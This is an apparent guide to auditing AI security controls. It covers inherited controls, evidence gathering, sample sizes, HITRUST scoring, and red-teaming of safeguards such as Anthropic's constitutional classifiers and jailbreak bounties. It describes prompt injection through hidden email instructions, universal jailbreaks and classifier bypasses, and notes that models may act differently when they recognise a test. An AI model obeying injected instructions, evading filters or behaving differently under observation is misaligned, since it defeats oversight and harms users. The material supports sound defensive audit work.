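An inherited control is one that a supplier operates and the customer relies on. Of HITRUST's 44 AI security requirements, a company can inherit 4 fully and 21 partly. Restricting access to the model can be the supplier's job alone. Logging inputs and outputs is usually shared, because each company logs its own layer. Designing the application so that a person can step in is the builder's job alone, and a company can't inherit threat modelling or the threat register. A company can inherit a control under the scheme only if the supplier takes part in HITRUST's inheritance programme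 and has an assessment that covers the requirement.

Kressel and colleagues expect most controls on purchased AI services to be hybrid, meaning that the buyer carries out part of each control and inherits the rest. They want the buyer to determine exactly which parts it inherits. In its AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance has the application builder mark every control as its own, inherited or the customer's, and justify each choice. The auditor reviews these markings for gaps and mistaken assumptions, then tests the controls the builder marked as its own.

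Mistakes tend to occur where two companies' duties meet. Suppose the shop uses a small open-source program to open email attachments, and its engineers believe that the cloud host keeps it up to date. The host updates the operating system but not the programs that run on it. Both companies could pass an audit of the duties they acknowledge while the program goes two years without an update. To find such gaps, the auditor compares the shop's list of inherited controls line by line with the host's statement of what it does. If a control is on the shop's list but not in the host's statement, neither company has taken responsibility for it.

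The AI Controls Matrix requires service agreements to cover change management, incident communication and the right to audit, among other things. Unless the contract guarantees notice of model updates, the shop can't test them before they take effect. A small customer can seldom negotiate such terms, so it may have to run its test complaints every morning to detect updates. This control is weaker because the assistant might already have misbehaved overnight, but the shop runs it and the auditor can examine it.

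### Evidence from a supplier's report

The shop's auditor usually can't visit the model supplier and has to work from other auditors' reports on it. The Cloud Security Alliance points to reports under SOC 2, ISO 27001 and STAR, its own assurance programme for cloud services, and tells the auditor to check whether those audits covered AI-specific risks.

The auditor also compares the period the supplier's report covers with the shop's own dates. If the report covers January to March and the shop switched to a new model on 14 June, the report provides no evidence about that model, though it may still support conclusions about how the supplier controls its staff's access. The auditor then reviews the exceptions, which are cases where the supplier's auditor found that a control had failed. An exception in the control over model releases matters to the shop, but one in the control over visitor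 badges probably doesn't.

The controls in these reports often rely on customers to take certain precautions too. The supplier's controls might depend on customers protecting their access keys, the codes that let their software use the model. If six of the shop's employees share one key and a former colleague still has it, the supplier's access control can work exactly as the report describes but give the shop little protection.

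Even a recent supplier's report with the right scope doesn't cover what the shop has built. It can be evidence that the supplier restricts who may release an update, but not that the assistant, with the shop's system prompt and refund tool, ignores instructions in an email, because the supplier's auditor never saw that combination. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors of AI customers to confirm that the customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits, and to look for risks that the providers haven't fully mitigated. In the matrix, the auditor should enter "supplier's report, January to March" beside an inherited control, so that nobody later mistakes it for one the auditor tested.

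### How a full matrix can mislead

Once the shop has dealt with the three findings, every threat has a control and no control lacks a threat. The matrix may still overstate the protection, because the same control can fill many rows. In the SAFE-AI table, least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access they need, appears against 10 of the 40 threats. Three of those 10 correspond to threats on the shop's list: hidden instructions, disclosure of data and the employee who alters the prompt. If the shop grants access too freely, protection against all three weakens at once, but the matrix does not change. A simple remedy is to count how many threats depend on each control and test the controls with the highest counts first.

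A row can also rely on another row to cover part of a threat. The table addresses several threats, such as the loss of a model, mainly with access controls. Kressel and colleagues concede that those controls don't deal with insiders, and refer the reader to the row on insider threats. That row adds monitoring and an insider-threat programme, but it also lists least privilege and separation of duties, which are themselves access controls. A company that follows the reference may find less new protection there than it expected.

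Two controls in one row may also fail together, which the matrix does not show. If the shop's filter misses 10% of hidden instructions and the assistant would obey 20% without the filter, 2% of attacks succeed when the two failures are independent. But if the filter runs on the same supplier's model as the assistant, wording that gets past the filter may well work on the assistant too. In the worst case, the assistant obeys every instruction that the filter misses, and 10% of attacks succeed.

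Threats that arise between components are the hardest to see in a matrix, because each row usually covers one component. Kressel and colleagues warn that configuration errors can go unnoticed when subsystems interact, and that it may be difficult to assess what someone could learn by combining the logs of several components. The shop's row on customer data has a problem of this sort. The matrix correctly records that the order lookup returns only the current customer's orders. Customers on chat have logged in, but the software identifies customers on email by the sender's address, which is easy to forge. The software therefore treats a stranger who forges a customer's address as that customer, and the lookup, working as designed, returns that customer's orders.

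Each component works as described, so an engineer who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. To catch such cases, the auditor walks through the system again and asks at each handover which assumptions the receiving program relies on and which control makes each one true. No control in the shop's matrix verifies the sender's address. The shop could add one by having the assistant send a login link to the address in the customer's account before discussing an order by email.

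## How do auditors establish that a control exists and operates?

The shop's records listed a filter for instructions hidden in emails, but the engineers had never connected it to the inbox. Auditors avoid relying on such records by gathering several kinds of evidence, because each kind leaves something unproved.

### Six ways of gathering evidence

The assessment procedures in SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022) use three methods: interview, examine and test. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts these procedures for organisations outside government that hold sensitive government information. It defines interviewing as holding discussions with the people involved, examining as reviewing or analysing things such as documents and settings, and testing as exercising a control under specified conditions to compare its actual and expected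 behaviour.

It helps to add observation, re-performance (repeating the control's work and comparing the results) and log analysis. NIST counts observing as a form of examining, but watching someone work and reading a policy support different conclusions. Here is what an auditor could learn about the shop's message filter from each method:

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
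|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Asks an engineer how the filter works | What staff believe and who is responsible | That the filter is running |
| Examine | Reads the specification and current settings | That the filter is switched on today | That it recognises a hidden instruction |
| Observe | Watches an employee handle an alert | That the employee knows the procedure | What happens when nobody is watching |
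| Test | Sends a message with a hidden instruction | That the filter blocks this message now | That it blocks other wording, or did so in May |
| Re-perform | Judges stored messages again and compares the verdicts | Whether the recorded verdicts were right | Anything about messages nobody stored |
| Analyse logs | Compares messages received with verdicts recorded | Whether the filter ran on every logged message | Whether the verdicts were right |

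HITRUST doesn't accept inquiry alone as evidence. Even a walkthrough, in which the assessor discusses each part of a requirement with the people who carry it out, is typically not enough for HITRUST. Interviews are still the quickest way to learn what the documents omit. For example, an engineer may mention that the filter slowed replies during a busy week and that somebody switched it off for an afternoon. The auditor then knows which logs to check.

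One test is often enough for a conventional rule. HITRUST (2023) lets an assessor test an automated control once, provided that the assessor also checks its configuration and repeats the test on every system where the control runs. This suits the shop's rule on refunds above €50. The shop's filter is built on a trained model and can fail intermittently, so the auditor needs to test it with many messages. This is true even though the shop could argue that the filter meets HITRUST's definition of an automated control, which is one that systems perform based on configurations, rulesets or programming.

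Log analysis can cover the whole period. If the assistant received 48,200 chat messages between April and June and the filter recorded 47,950 verdicts, 250 messages went through unchecked. The software might be passing messages on whenever the filter takes more than two seconds. The engineers may not know about this, and a test run when traffic is light wouldn't reveal it. The analysis depends on a complete and accurate log, so the auditor should find out who can edit it and whether any messages bypass it.

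Some companies use compliance software that queries their systems and collects the evidence automatically. HITRUST requires assessors to verify that the software queried the right system for the right dates, and doesn't let them rely on the software's conclusions about whether the company meets a requirement.

HITRUST requires further work to reconcile conflicting evidence. An auditor can still reach a finding when there is too little evidence. Ross and Pillitteri allow only two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and an assessor who could not obtain enough information may record "other than satisfied". Withholding a log can therefore still result in an adverse finding for the owner.

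### AIS-04 step by step

Control AIS-04 in the AI Controls Matrix requires a secure process for developing software, from requirements analysis to operation. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit procedure for model developers combines interviews, documents and records in a sensible order. The shop trains no models, so the auditor in this example visits its supplier.

The auditor first interviews the people who lead model development about how they build security into training, validation and distribution. Engineers then explain how they protect the data they prepare for training and how they track versions. At this stage the auditor is mainly collecting claims to check.

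The auditor next reads the policies, which should name the responsible roles and an accountable official, require an annual review and list the events that trigger an update. They should also cover every phase from design to operation, as well as specific topics such as threat modelling, open-source components and the security of notebooks, the interactive documents in which researchers try out code. For some of these topics, including secure coding standards, the Cloud Security Alliance accepts a compensating control, so a missing rule isn't automatically a finding.

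The auditor next checks the inventory of models, which they also use to find missing threat models. The inventory comes from the model registry and experiment-tracking software, and it must include fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. The auditor compares it with the training logs, the repositories of model architectures, and the pipelines that put models into service.

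The auditor then selects a representative sample of models and inspects the records for each. The records should show that the supplier carried out adversarial testing, privacy evaluations and bias assessments before release. The auditor also looks at the threat model, code samples, the list of open-source components, vulnerability scans and the tickets for fixing what the scans found. Standard security tests can't detect AI-specific weaknesses, so the Cloud Security Alliance wants the developer to build adversarial and bias tests into its process.

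The auditor also verifies that the supplier signs its model files, keeps them under version control and validates them before deployment. These checks matter because a test report is evidence about a deployed model only if the supplier deployed the same file it tested.

### Why the population must be complete

The population is all the items from which the auditor draws a sample. Suppose the supplier's registry lists 30 models, but the deployment logs list 33 in service. Employees fine-tuned the other three in a hurry for individual clients and skipped both the registry and the adversarial tests. About 9% of the models in service are untested, but an auditor who relied on the registry would find no failures even after inspecting all 30.

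A larger sample can't correct for models missing from the list. The omission is also unlikely to be harmless, because people who skip one step tend to skip others, so the missing models are more likely to have failed than the listed ones. NIST calls for a representative sample even at "basic", its lowest level of coverage, and a sample drawn from an incomplete list can't represent the models left off it.

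HITRUST warns assessors against drawing the population from a source that contains only compliant items. Its example is an assessor who tests whether computers have antivirus software by sampling from the antivirus program's own list. Auditors of AI systems can easily make the same mistake. If the shop's auditor selects refunds from the log of approvals, every one will have an approval. The auditor should select refunds from the payment records, and messages from the mail server and chat software rather than the filter's log.

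HITRUST also requires all items in a population to go through the same process. Chat and email at the shop have different controls, so the auditor should sample them separately. To test whether a control worked over time, the assessor needs a population that covers at least 90 consecutive days and begins no more than a year before fieldwork. The control must also have operated in its current state for at least 90 days before testing.

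The 90-day rule is awkward for controls that developers retrain often. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major model releases came roughly every 110 days. If a developer retrained its filter for each release at that pace, an assessor would have about 20 days to test each version before the next replaced it.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor draws *n* refunds at random and finds an approval for every one. If a share *p* of all refunds lacked approval, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor sets this chance at 5% and solves for *p*. The result is the largest failure rate consistent with no failures at 95% confidence:

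*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Items tested, with no failures | Largest consistent failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For manual controls performed as needed, HITRUST's 2023 scoring guide sets a minimum sample of 25 items from a population of 250 or more, 10% from a population of 50 to 249, and 3 items from a smaller population. A sample of 25 with no failures can therefore come from a control that fails about one time in nine. That failure rate may be tolerable in a control on €60 refunds, but hardly in one on an agent that can delete a database.

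The shop had 212 refunds above €50, so the minimum sample would be 22. Three of the 212 had no approval, and a random sample of 22 would have about a 72% chance of including none of them. If the payment log and the approvals are both electronic, the auditor should compare all 212 instead.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The population is complete and the auditor draws from it at random. Twenty-five refunds from one afternoon are evidence about that afternoon.
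- The population is much larger than the sample. If it isn't, the true limit is somewhat lower.
- The auditor recognises every failure. A forged approval that looks genuine would count as a success.
- There are no failures at all in the sample. A single failure in 25 raises the limit to about 18%.
- Nothing important changes afterwards. The result describes the period sampled, and extends to next month only if the model, the settings and the kind of requests stay the same.

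At 95% confidence, a control with a failure rate above the limit would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, which is not the same as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit. Attackers don't send messages at random, so a low failure rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

### Four AI controls

For most AI controls, evidence of design and evidence of operation come from different sources. The table lists the evidence an auditor would want for four common controls.

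| Control | Evidence for design | Evidence for operation |
|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | A specification tied to threats in the register, the filter's place in the system, results on messages with known answers | Settings and change history, a verdict for every message, re-performance on a sample |
| Human approval of an agent's action | Software that withholds the action until approval, the approver's authority, the information on the approver's screen | An approval that precedes each action, time spent per request, the share refused |
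| Pre-release test gate | Pass marks set before testing, rules on who may override them, a pipeline that blocks untested models | A report on the right file dated before each release, records of failures and overrides |
| Restricted access to model weights | A list of permitted roles, a list of every place that holds a copy | A list of accounts generated by the system, access logs, a blocked attempt from an ordinary account |

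The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that a developer's input filter covers attacks in several languages and in media other than text. Auditors also check that red-team findings lead to improvements and that the developer monitors the filter's effectiveness with metrics. An output filter must also address excessive agency, since an output can be an action.

Random sampling is a poor way to find out how many attacks a filter misses. If one message in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, a random sample of 59 has only about a 0.6% chance of including one. The auditor therefore adds messages with known hidden instructions to the sample. The auditor can still use ordinary messages to check whether the filter ran and how often it blocked harmless ones.

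Human approval is partly automatic, because software holds the action until a person decides. HITRUST lets the assessor test the automatic part once and check its configuration, while testing a proper sample for the human part. For the human part, the auditor checks that approvals exist and looks for signs that the employee didn't review the requests. An employee who approved 40 requests in three minutes can't have read them, and one who has never refused a request may not be checking.

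With management's consent, the auditor can also plant false claims among the real ones. If the employee approves 14 of 20 planted claims, the control operates on every refund but stops only 30% of the false ones. Whether the employee or the control's design is at fault depends partly on what the screen shows, since even a careful employee can't recognise a false claim from only a name and an amount.

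At a test gate, the developer decides whether a new model is safe enough to release. The Cloud Security Alliance requires criteria for accepting new versions, and has auditors check that the developer documents what has changed since the previous version and who approved the release. There are usually few releases, so the auditor should examine all of them. A sample of three would meet HITRUST's minimum for 40 releases, but even if 24 of the 40 had skipped the tests, the auditor would have more than a 5% chance of picking three that had not.

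Suppose the supplier has a report marked "pass" for each of its 12 releases, but one report is dated two days after the release, and for another, somebody lowered the pass mark from 95% to 92% the day before the test. Both are findings, so the dates need particular attention. If no model has ever failed, the auditor can try to release a deliberately failing model in a copy of the deployment system, because a long series of passes doesn't prove that the gate can block a release.

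Auditors can check access to model weights without an AI-specific procedure. Under Ross and Pillitteri's procedure for privileged accounts, the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined who may have such accounts and whether it restricts the accounts to those people. The evidence can include a system-generated list of accounts, configuration settings, audit records, interviews with administrators and a test of the mechanism that limits access.

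Suppose the supplier's policy allows 14 named people to read the weights, but the system lists 23 accounts with access. Six of the extra accounts belong to programs, and three belong to people who have moved to other projects. The auditor reports those three as a finding because they violate the policy. The six may be legitimate, but anyone who can change one of those programs can probably read the weights through it, so the auditor has to find out who can change them. Even if the auditor finds nothing wrong, this doesn't prove that nobody has stolen the weights, because access logs may miss a copy on a researcher's computer.

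### HITRUST's five scoring levels

HITRUST converts the evidence for each requirement into a score for up to five levels of maturity. Applied to its requirement for input filtering, the levels are roughly as follows:

1. **Policy.** The company has a current document that makes the filter mandatory.
2. **Procedure.** The company has written instructions detailed enough for a qualified person to carry out the requirement.
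3. **Implemented.** The filter operates as intended on all systems in the assessment.
4. **Measured.** Someone measures whether the filter works and reviews the results at least once a year.
5. **Managed.** The company investigates problems that the measurements reveal and corrects them.

At the measured level, HITRUST distinguishes a measure from a metric. The percentage of messages the filter checked in June can be a measure. It becomes a metric if the company tracks it over time against a stated target, such as 99.9%. A company gets more credit if people independent of the control's owner prepare and review the figures. The measured and managed levels are optional in the r2 assessment, and HITRUST's two smaller assessments, the i1 and e1, score only implementation.

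At each level, the assessor considers strength (how rigorously the company meets the requirement) and coverage (how much of the requirement it meets). Together these determine one of five ratings, from non-compliant to fully compliant, which earn 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the points. According to Wolf & Company, an assessor firm, policy counts for 15% of a control's total score and procedure for 20%. A filter that is documented but not implemented can therefore earn 35 points out of 100. Averaging that score with one perfect control's gives 67.5, above the 62 that a domain needs for the r2 certificate. However, HITRUST typically records such a failure as a gap in the final report or requires a corrective action plan.

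A partial score at the implemented level doesn't measure the share of attacks a control stops. If chat and email count equally, the shop's filter, which covers chat but not email, averages 50%, or "partially compliant". An attacker who knows about the gap will choose email, so the filter could stop fewer than half the attacks.

A company can raise the score further by weighting systems by the number of transactions they process, which HITRUST allows if the company documents its reasons. If 90% of the shop's messages arrive by chat and HITRUST accepts the weighting, the average rises to 90%. Any score of 90% or higher counts as fully compliant, so the filter gets full points for implementation even though the inbox is still unfiltered.

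Under HITRUST, a company can earn the full implementation score for a control that nobody performed in the year before fieldwork, as long as the assessor confirms this with more than an interview. This is reasonable for a hiring procedure when the company has hired nobody. It is less reassuring for an emergency switch that cuts an agent off from its tools, because the switch may be broken, so the auditor should ask for a drill.

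An auditor should therefore record each control's coverage and test results in the traceability matrix instead of copying scores. For the threat of hidden instructions, the entry "chat: 59 known attacks sent, none missed; email: no filter" is much more useful than "90%".

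## How are safeguards tested against someone trying to defeat them?

The shop's traceability matrix now has the entry "chat: 59 known attacks sent, none missed" beside the threat of hidden instructions. If those 59 messages were a random sample of the attacks the shop will face, the auditor could conclude that the filter misses at most 5% of attacks. But attackers look for a kind of message the filter misses and then send only that kind.

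Suppose there are 20 kinds of attack, all equally common in the auditor's tests. Filter A stops 95% of each kind. Filter B stops every attack of 19 kinds and none of the twentieth. Both stop 95% of attacks overall. An attacker facing filter A needs about 20 attempts for each success and sets off about 19 alarms. An attacker who discovers that filter B misses the twentieth kind gets through every time, sets off no further alarms, and can tell others how to do it.

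Adversarial testers search for ways to break a safeguard instead of verifying that it is there, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The most useful result is how much time, skill or money it took to get through reliably. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its testers got through the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They didn't break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone with a larger budget might.

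### From requirement to decision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published a five-step process in February 2025 for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. For example, if the developer's usage policy forbids customers to use the model for cyber attacks, the developer would state that the safeguards must prevent that use. AISI also recommends that the developer name the attackers it has in mind and state any assumptions about them.

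The shop could write: "Someone who can send us emails, has no access to our systems and spends up to 40 hours on it must not be able to obtain refunds through hidden instructions." The 40-hour limit matters because enough effort eventually defeats most safeguards, so every system would fail a requirement that set no limit. According to Computer Weekly, AISI found that every system it tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the time its red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

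The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. AISI sorts them into three kinds. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep attackers away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time. The shop's message filter is a system safeguard and its customer login is an access safeguard. If nobody updates the filter when new attacks appear, the shop has no maintenance safeguard, and the auditor should ask why.

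The next step is to gather evidence, which can include red teaming of the whole set of safeguards or of single components, tests on existing collections of attacks, and automated attacks by other AI systems. AISI wants third parties to gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to measure how much effort an attacker needs. Experts draw up a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of a red team tries to get them fulfilled. The developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours each member spent. If a curve stays flat for 30 hours and then jumps from one request to eight, that person has probably found a universal method. A slow, steady climb suggests that each request took additional work.

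The developer then adjusts the curves for safeguards tested separately, such as account bans. Suppose a red teamer whose account is exempt from bans needs 30 hours, while a real attacker would also lose five accounts and take two hours to replace each. The adjusted total is 40 hours. An auditor should check what triggers a ban. If the trigger is the filter, bans slow an attacker's search for a method that gets past the filter, but don't slow the attacker's use of that method once it is found.

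AISI asks the developer to plan regular reassessment, then decide whether both the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The shop might repeat its tests every month and whenever its supplier changes the model. It should also set its pass mark before testing, for the same reason that a developer should not lower one the day before a release. The risk assessment should address how much harm the remaining successful attacks could cause.

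*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how many harmless requests it blocks. An auditor needs both figures, because a filter that refused every request would pass any red-team test but also block all harmless use.

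### Anthropic's tests of its constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed tests of one safeguard, its constitutional classifiers. These filters sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

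In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. Participants had to get answers to ten harmful questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unprotected model's.

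This is good evidence about the version that people attacked, but that version was a prototype that refused far more requests than later ones. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version and evaluated it with automated tests. With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of attacks held back from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. An auditor can't credit either version with both results, because people spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, while the small rise in refusals was measured on the later version.

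A mistake in the software surrounding a classifier led to one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The software briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. A red team that had tested only the classifier would have missed this.

Published defences have often done worse against attackers who adapt to them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing of Anthropic's earlier design uncovered two classes of attack that could evade it. They developed three successors and invited people to try to get past each one and obtain answers to eight questions, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method got answers to more than five of the questions, each scoring at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer.

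| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic also ran this version in the background on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which suggests an almost eightfold improvement. Compared with their own rebuilt copy of the earlier design, refusals fell by only about a third.

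The ranking by vulnerabilities is also less certain than it looks. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the earlier design's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but one person may make thousands of similar attempts, so the real uncertainty is greater. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before it tested the last two versions, so the conditions were not the same throughout.

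The testers' skill made a large difference. In the bounty programme, nobody got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. An auditor who had read only the bounty results would have underestimated what a capable attacker could do.

### When two layers miss the same attacks

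The shop's message filter and the assistant's trained resistance to hidden instructions may fail on the same attempts, and the traceability matrix doesn't show this. If each stops 90% of attempts, 1% get through when their failures are independent and 10% when both miss the same attempts. A report that lists only the 90% for each layer is consistent with either result.

To find out whether an assistant and its filter fail independently, the auditor has testers send the same attacks to the filter alone and to the assistant with the filter switched off, then counts the attacks that defeat both. Suppose each layer misses 100 attacks out of 1,000. If the failures were independent, about 10 attacks would defeat both. If the auditor counts 60, the two layers together let through 6% of attacks, six times the 1% expected from independent failures.

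A small test can't establish whether the filter and the assistant fail independently. With 100 attacks, about 10 get past the filter. Even if the failures are independent, there is a 7% chance that three or more of those 10 also get past the assistant. The auditor can save effort by collecting perhaps 100 attacks known to defeat the filter and trying only those on the assistant.

The auditor should also calculate the overlap in what the layers miss separately for each kind of attack, because a serious attacker won't bother with crude ones. Suppose each of two layers stops every crude attack but misses 20% of skilled ones. If half the attacks are crude, each layer stops 90% overall. But even if the layers fail independently on skilled attacks, 4% of those get through both.

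Layers built in different ways seem to overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. Two classifiers based on separate language models tended to agree about which exchanges were harmful, so combining their scores improved protection only modestly. A linear probe, a cheap calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, agreed with them less, and combining it with one of the two gave the best protection. The classifiers had all learned from similar training data, so the difference in construction was useful by itself.

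How the layers are connected also matters. In the final version of Anthropic's system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier. An attack that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, 19% would get through, because an attack succeeds if either one misses it. The remedy is to set the probe to flag generously, which does little harm because a flag leads only to a second check. Frontier Model Forum expects reviewers to check whether layered defences prevent single points of failure, which in this arrangement means examining the probe.

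### Checking someone else's red-team report

Auditors often have to rely on attacks that other people carried out. Suppose a security firm tested the shop's assistant in May. Two testers spent five days on it and found three weaknesses. After the shop fixed them, the testers got no undeserved refunds.

The auditor first compares the test's scope with the threat register. The register has nine threats that involve an attacker, but the testers tried only five, all through chat. The other four threats and the inbox were not tested. GovAI's report recommends judging safeguards for each major way a model is offered, because the same model may come with different safeguards on different platforms. A supplier's test of its own chat service may therefore be weak evidence about the version the shop reaches through an API.

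The auditor should also ask how long the testers worked, how experienced they were, whether they used automated tools and when they made progress. Two people working for five days put in about 80 hours, so their report is no evidence about an attacker who spends 200. If they found all three weaknesses on the last day, they were probably still learning, and another week might have produced more. Total hours can also mislead. Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system, but the successful method took only 30 hours to find.

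Outside testers may have had less time than they wanted. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days for testing Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its tests and then received four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

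The auditor then checks that the testers attacked the version now in use, with the same settings. The shop changed its model on 14 June, so a report from May is about the old one. Test conditions can also change what a result means. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network after AISI had switched off their safeguards. The models' success is evidence of what they can do, but not of whether their safeguards work. The network was also small and had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

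Test results depend partly on the access testers are given. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving them a model with representative safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities so they don't spend time rediscovering them, and a clear policy on what content is allowed. If testers with this information still fail, that is better evidence that the safeguards work than if they had to guess. But testers whose accounts can't be banned have an easier time than real attackers. The auditor should record such advantages and handicaps next to the result.

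Finally, the auditor looks for proof, beyond a closed ticket, that someone retested the fixes. The original testers should try variations of each successful attack on the repaired system, not just repeat the message that worked, because an engineer may have blocked only that message. Someone should also rerun the earlier tests, including those on genuine complaints, in case the fix opened another gap or made the filter block honest customers.

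### Results outside the test

Evaluators are cautious about how much their results show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds many more sources of variation. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, considers evaluations among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models, but finds it hard to say at any given time whether they are sufficient.

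A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, warns that models now understand their circumstances so well that researchers are losing the ability to study how they act when they believe nobody is watching. A model that recognises a red team might refuse more carefully than it would with customers, so the auditor should place less weight on tests of its refusals than on tests of the shop's €50 rule, which works the same way whatever the model believes.

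After release, a system faces far more attackers than any red team could include, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous methods might be discovered only then. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends measuring risk continuously during deployment, for example through repeated evaluations or a standing reward for jailbreaks. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer can then strengthen its safeguards or change how it offers the model.

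An auditor can examine such an arrangement like any other control, by asking what result triggers action, who has to act and how quickly. The shop could offer €500 to anyone who obtains an undeserved refund from a test copy of the assistant, and stop refunds by email within an hour of a valid claim for the reward. The auditor could test the one-hour limit by having a colleague submit a claim on a Saturday night.

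## Is the risk that remains acceptable?

Suppose the shop has now connected its message filter to the inbox. Testers send a copy of the assistant 100 emails with hidden instructions, and three of the emails obtain a refund. Whether three is too many depends on the shop's risk tolerance.

### Who sets the limit

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Under the framework, organisations should follow any limits set by law, their regulator or their industry, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no limits exist. According to NIST, an organisation's governing authorities, such as its board, can set the policies that direct this tolerance, and management then aligns the technical work with those policies.

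As a result, two shops with the same assistant and test results can get opposite audit conclusions. A shop that tolerates losses of €1,000 a year might fail while one that tolerates €10,000 passes, and both could truthfully say that they follow NIST. Anyone who relies on such an audit therefore needs to know the limit before reading the result. An auditor can still object to an excessive limit, because NIST asks for a reasonable one. NIST also says that development and deployment should stop safely where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them.

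The people who set the limit may not be the people harmed. The shop pays for undeserved refunds, but if the assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger, the customer is harmed. A limit on the shop's losses doesn't cover that threat, so the shop needs a separate limit for it.

Many written tolerances are too vague to test. "We have a low appetite for fraud" is compatible with any result. The shop could instead write "Expected losses from hidden instructions must not exceed €2,500 a year, at 95% confidence." This version specifies the threat, the unit, the period and the strength of evidence required. If an owner can't put a vague tolerance into numbers, it often helps to ask what result would make them switch the system off.

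If no one has set a risk tolerance, the auditor reports that as a finding and asks the owner to set one, preferably before the owner sees the test results. An owner who already knows that losses might reach €3,800 will be tempted to choose €4,000. The auditor shouldn't pick the figure, because they would then be auditing their own decision. If the owner refuses to set a tolerance, the auditor can report the estimated loss and its range without concluding whether it is acceptable.

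### The refund calculation

The shop's logs suggest about 1,000 hostile emails a year. Because of the approval rule, each success costs at most €50. The residual risk is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the loss from each:

| | Success rate | Successes a year | Loss a year | Limit of €2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 3% | 30 | €1,500 | Pass |
| 95% upper bound | 7.6% | 76 | €3,800 | Fail |

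The point estimate is simply the 3 successes in 100 attempts. The upper bound is the success rate *p* at which a test of 100 emails would have only a 5% chance of finding three or fewer successes:

Σ (from *k* = 0 to 3) C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*) = 0.05

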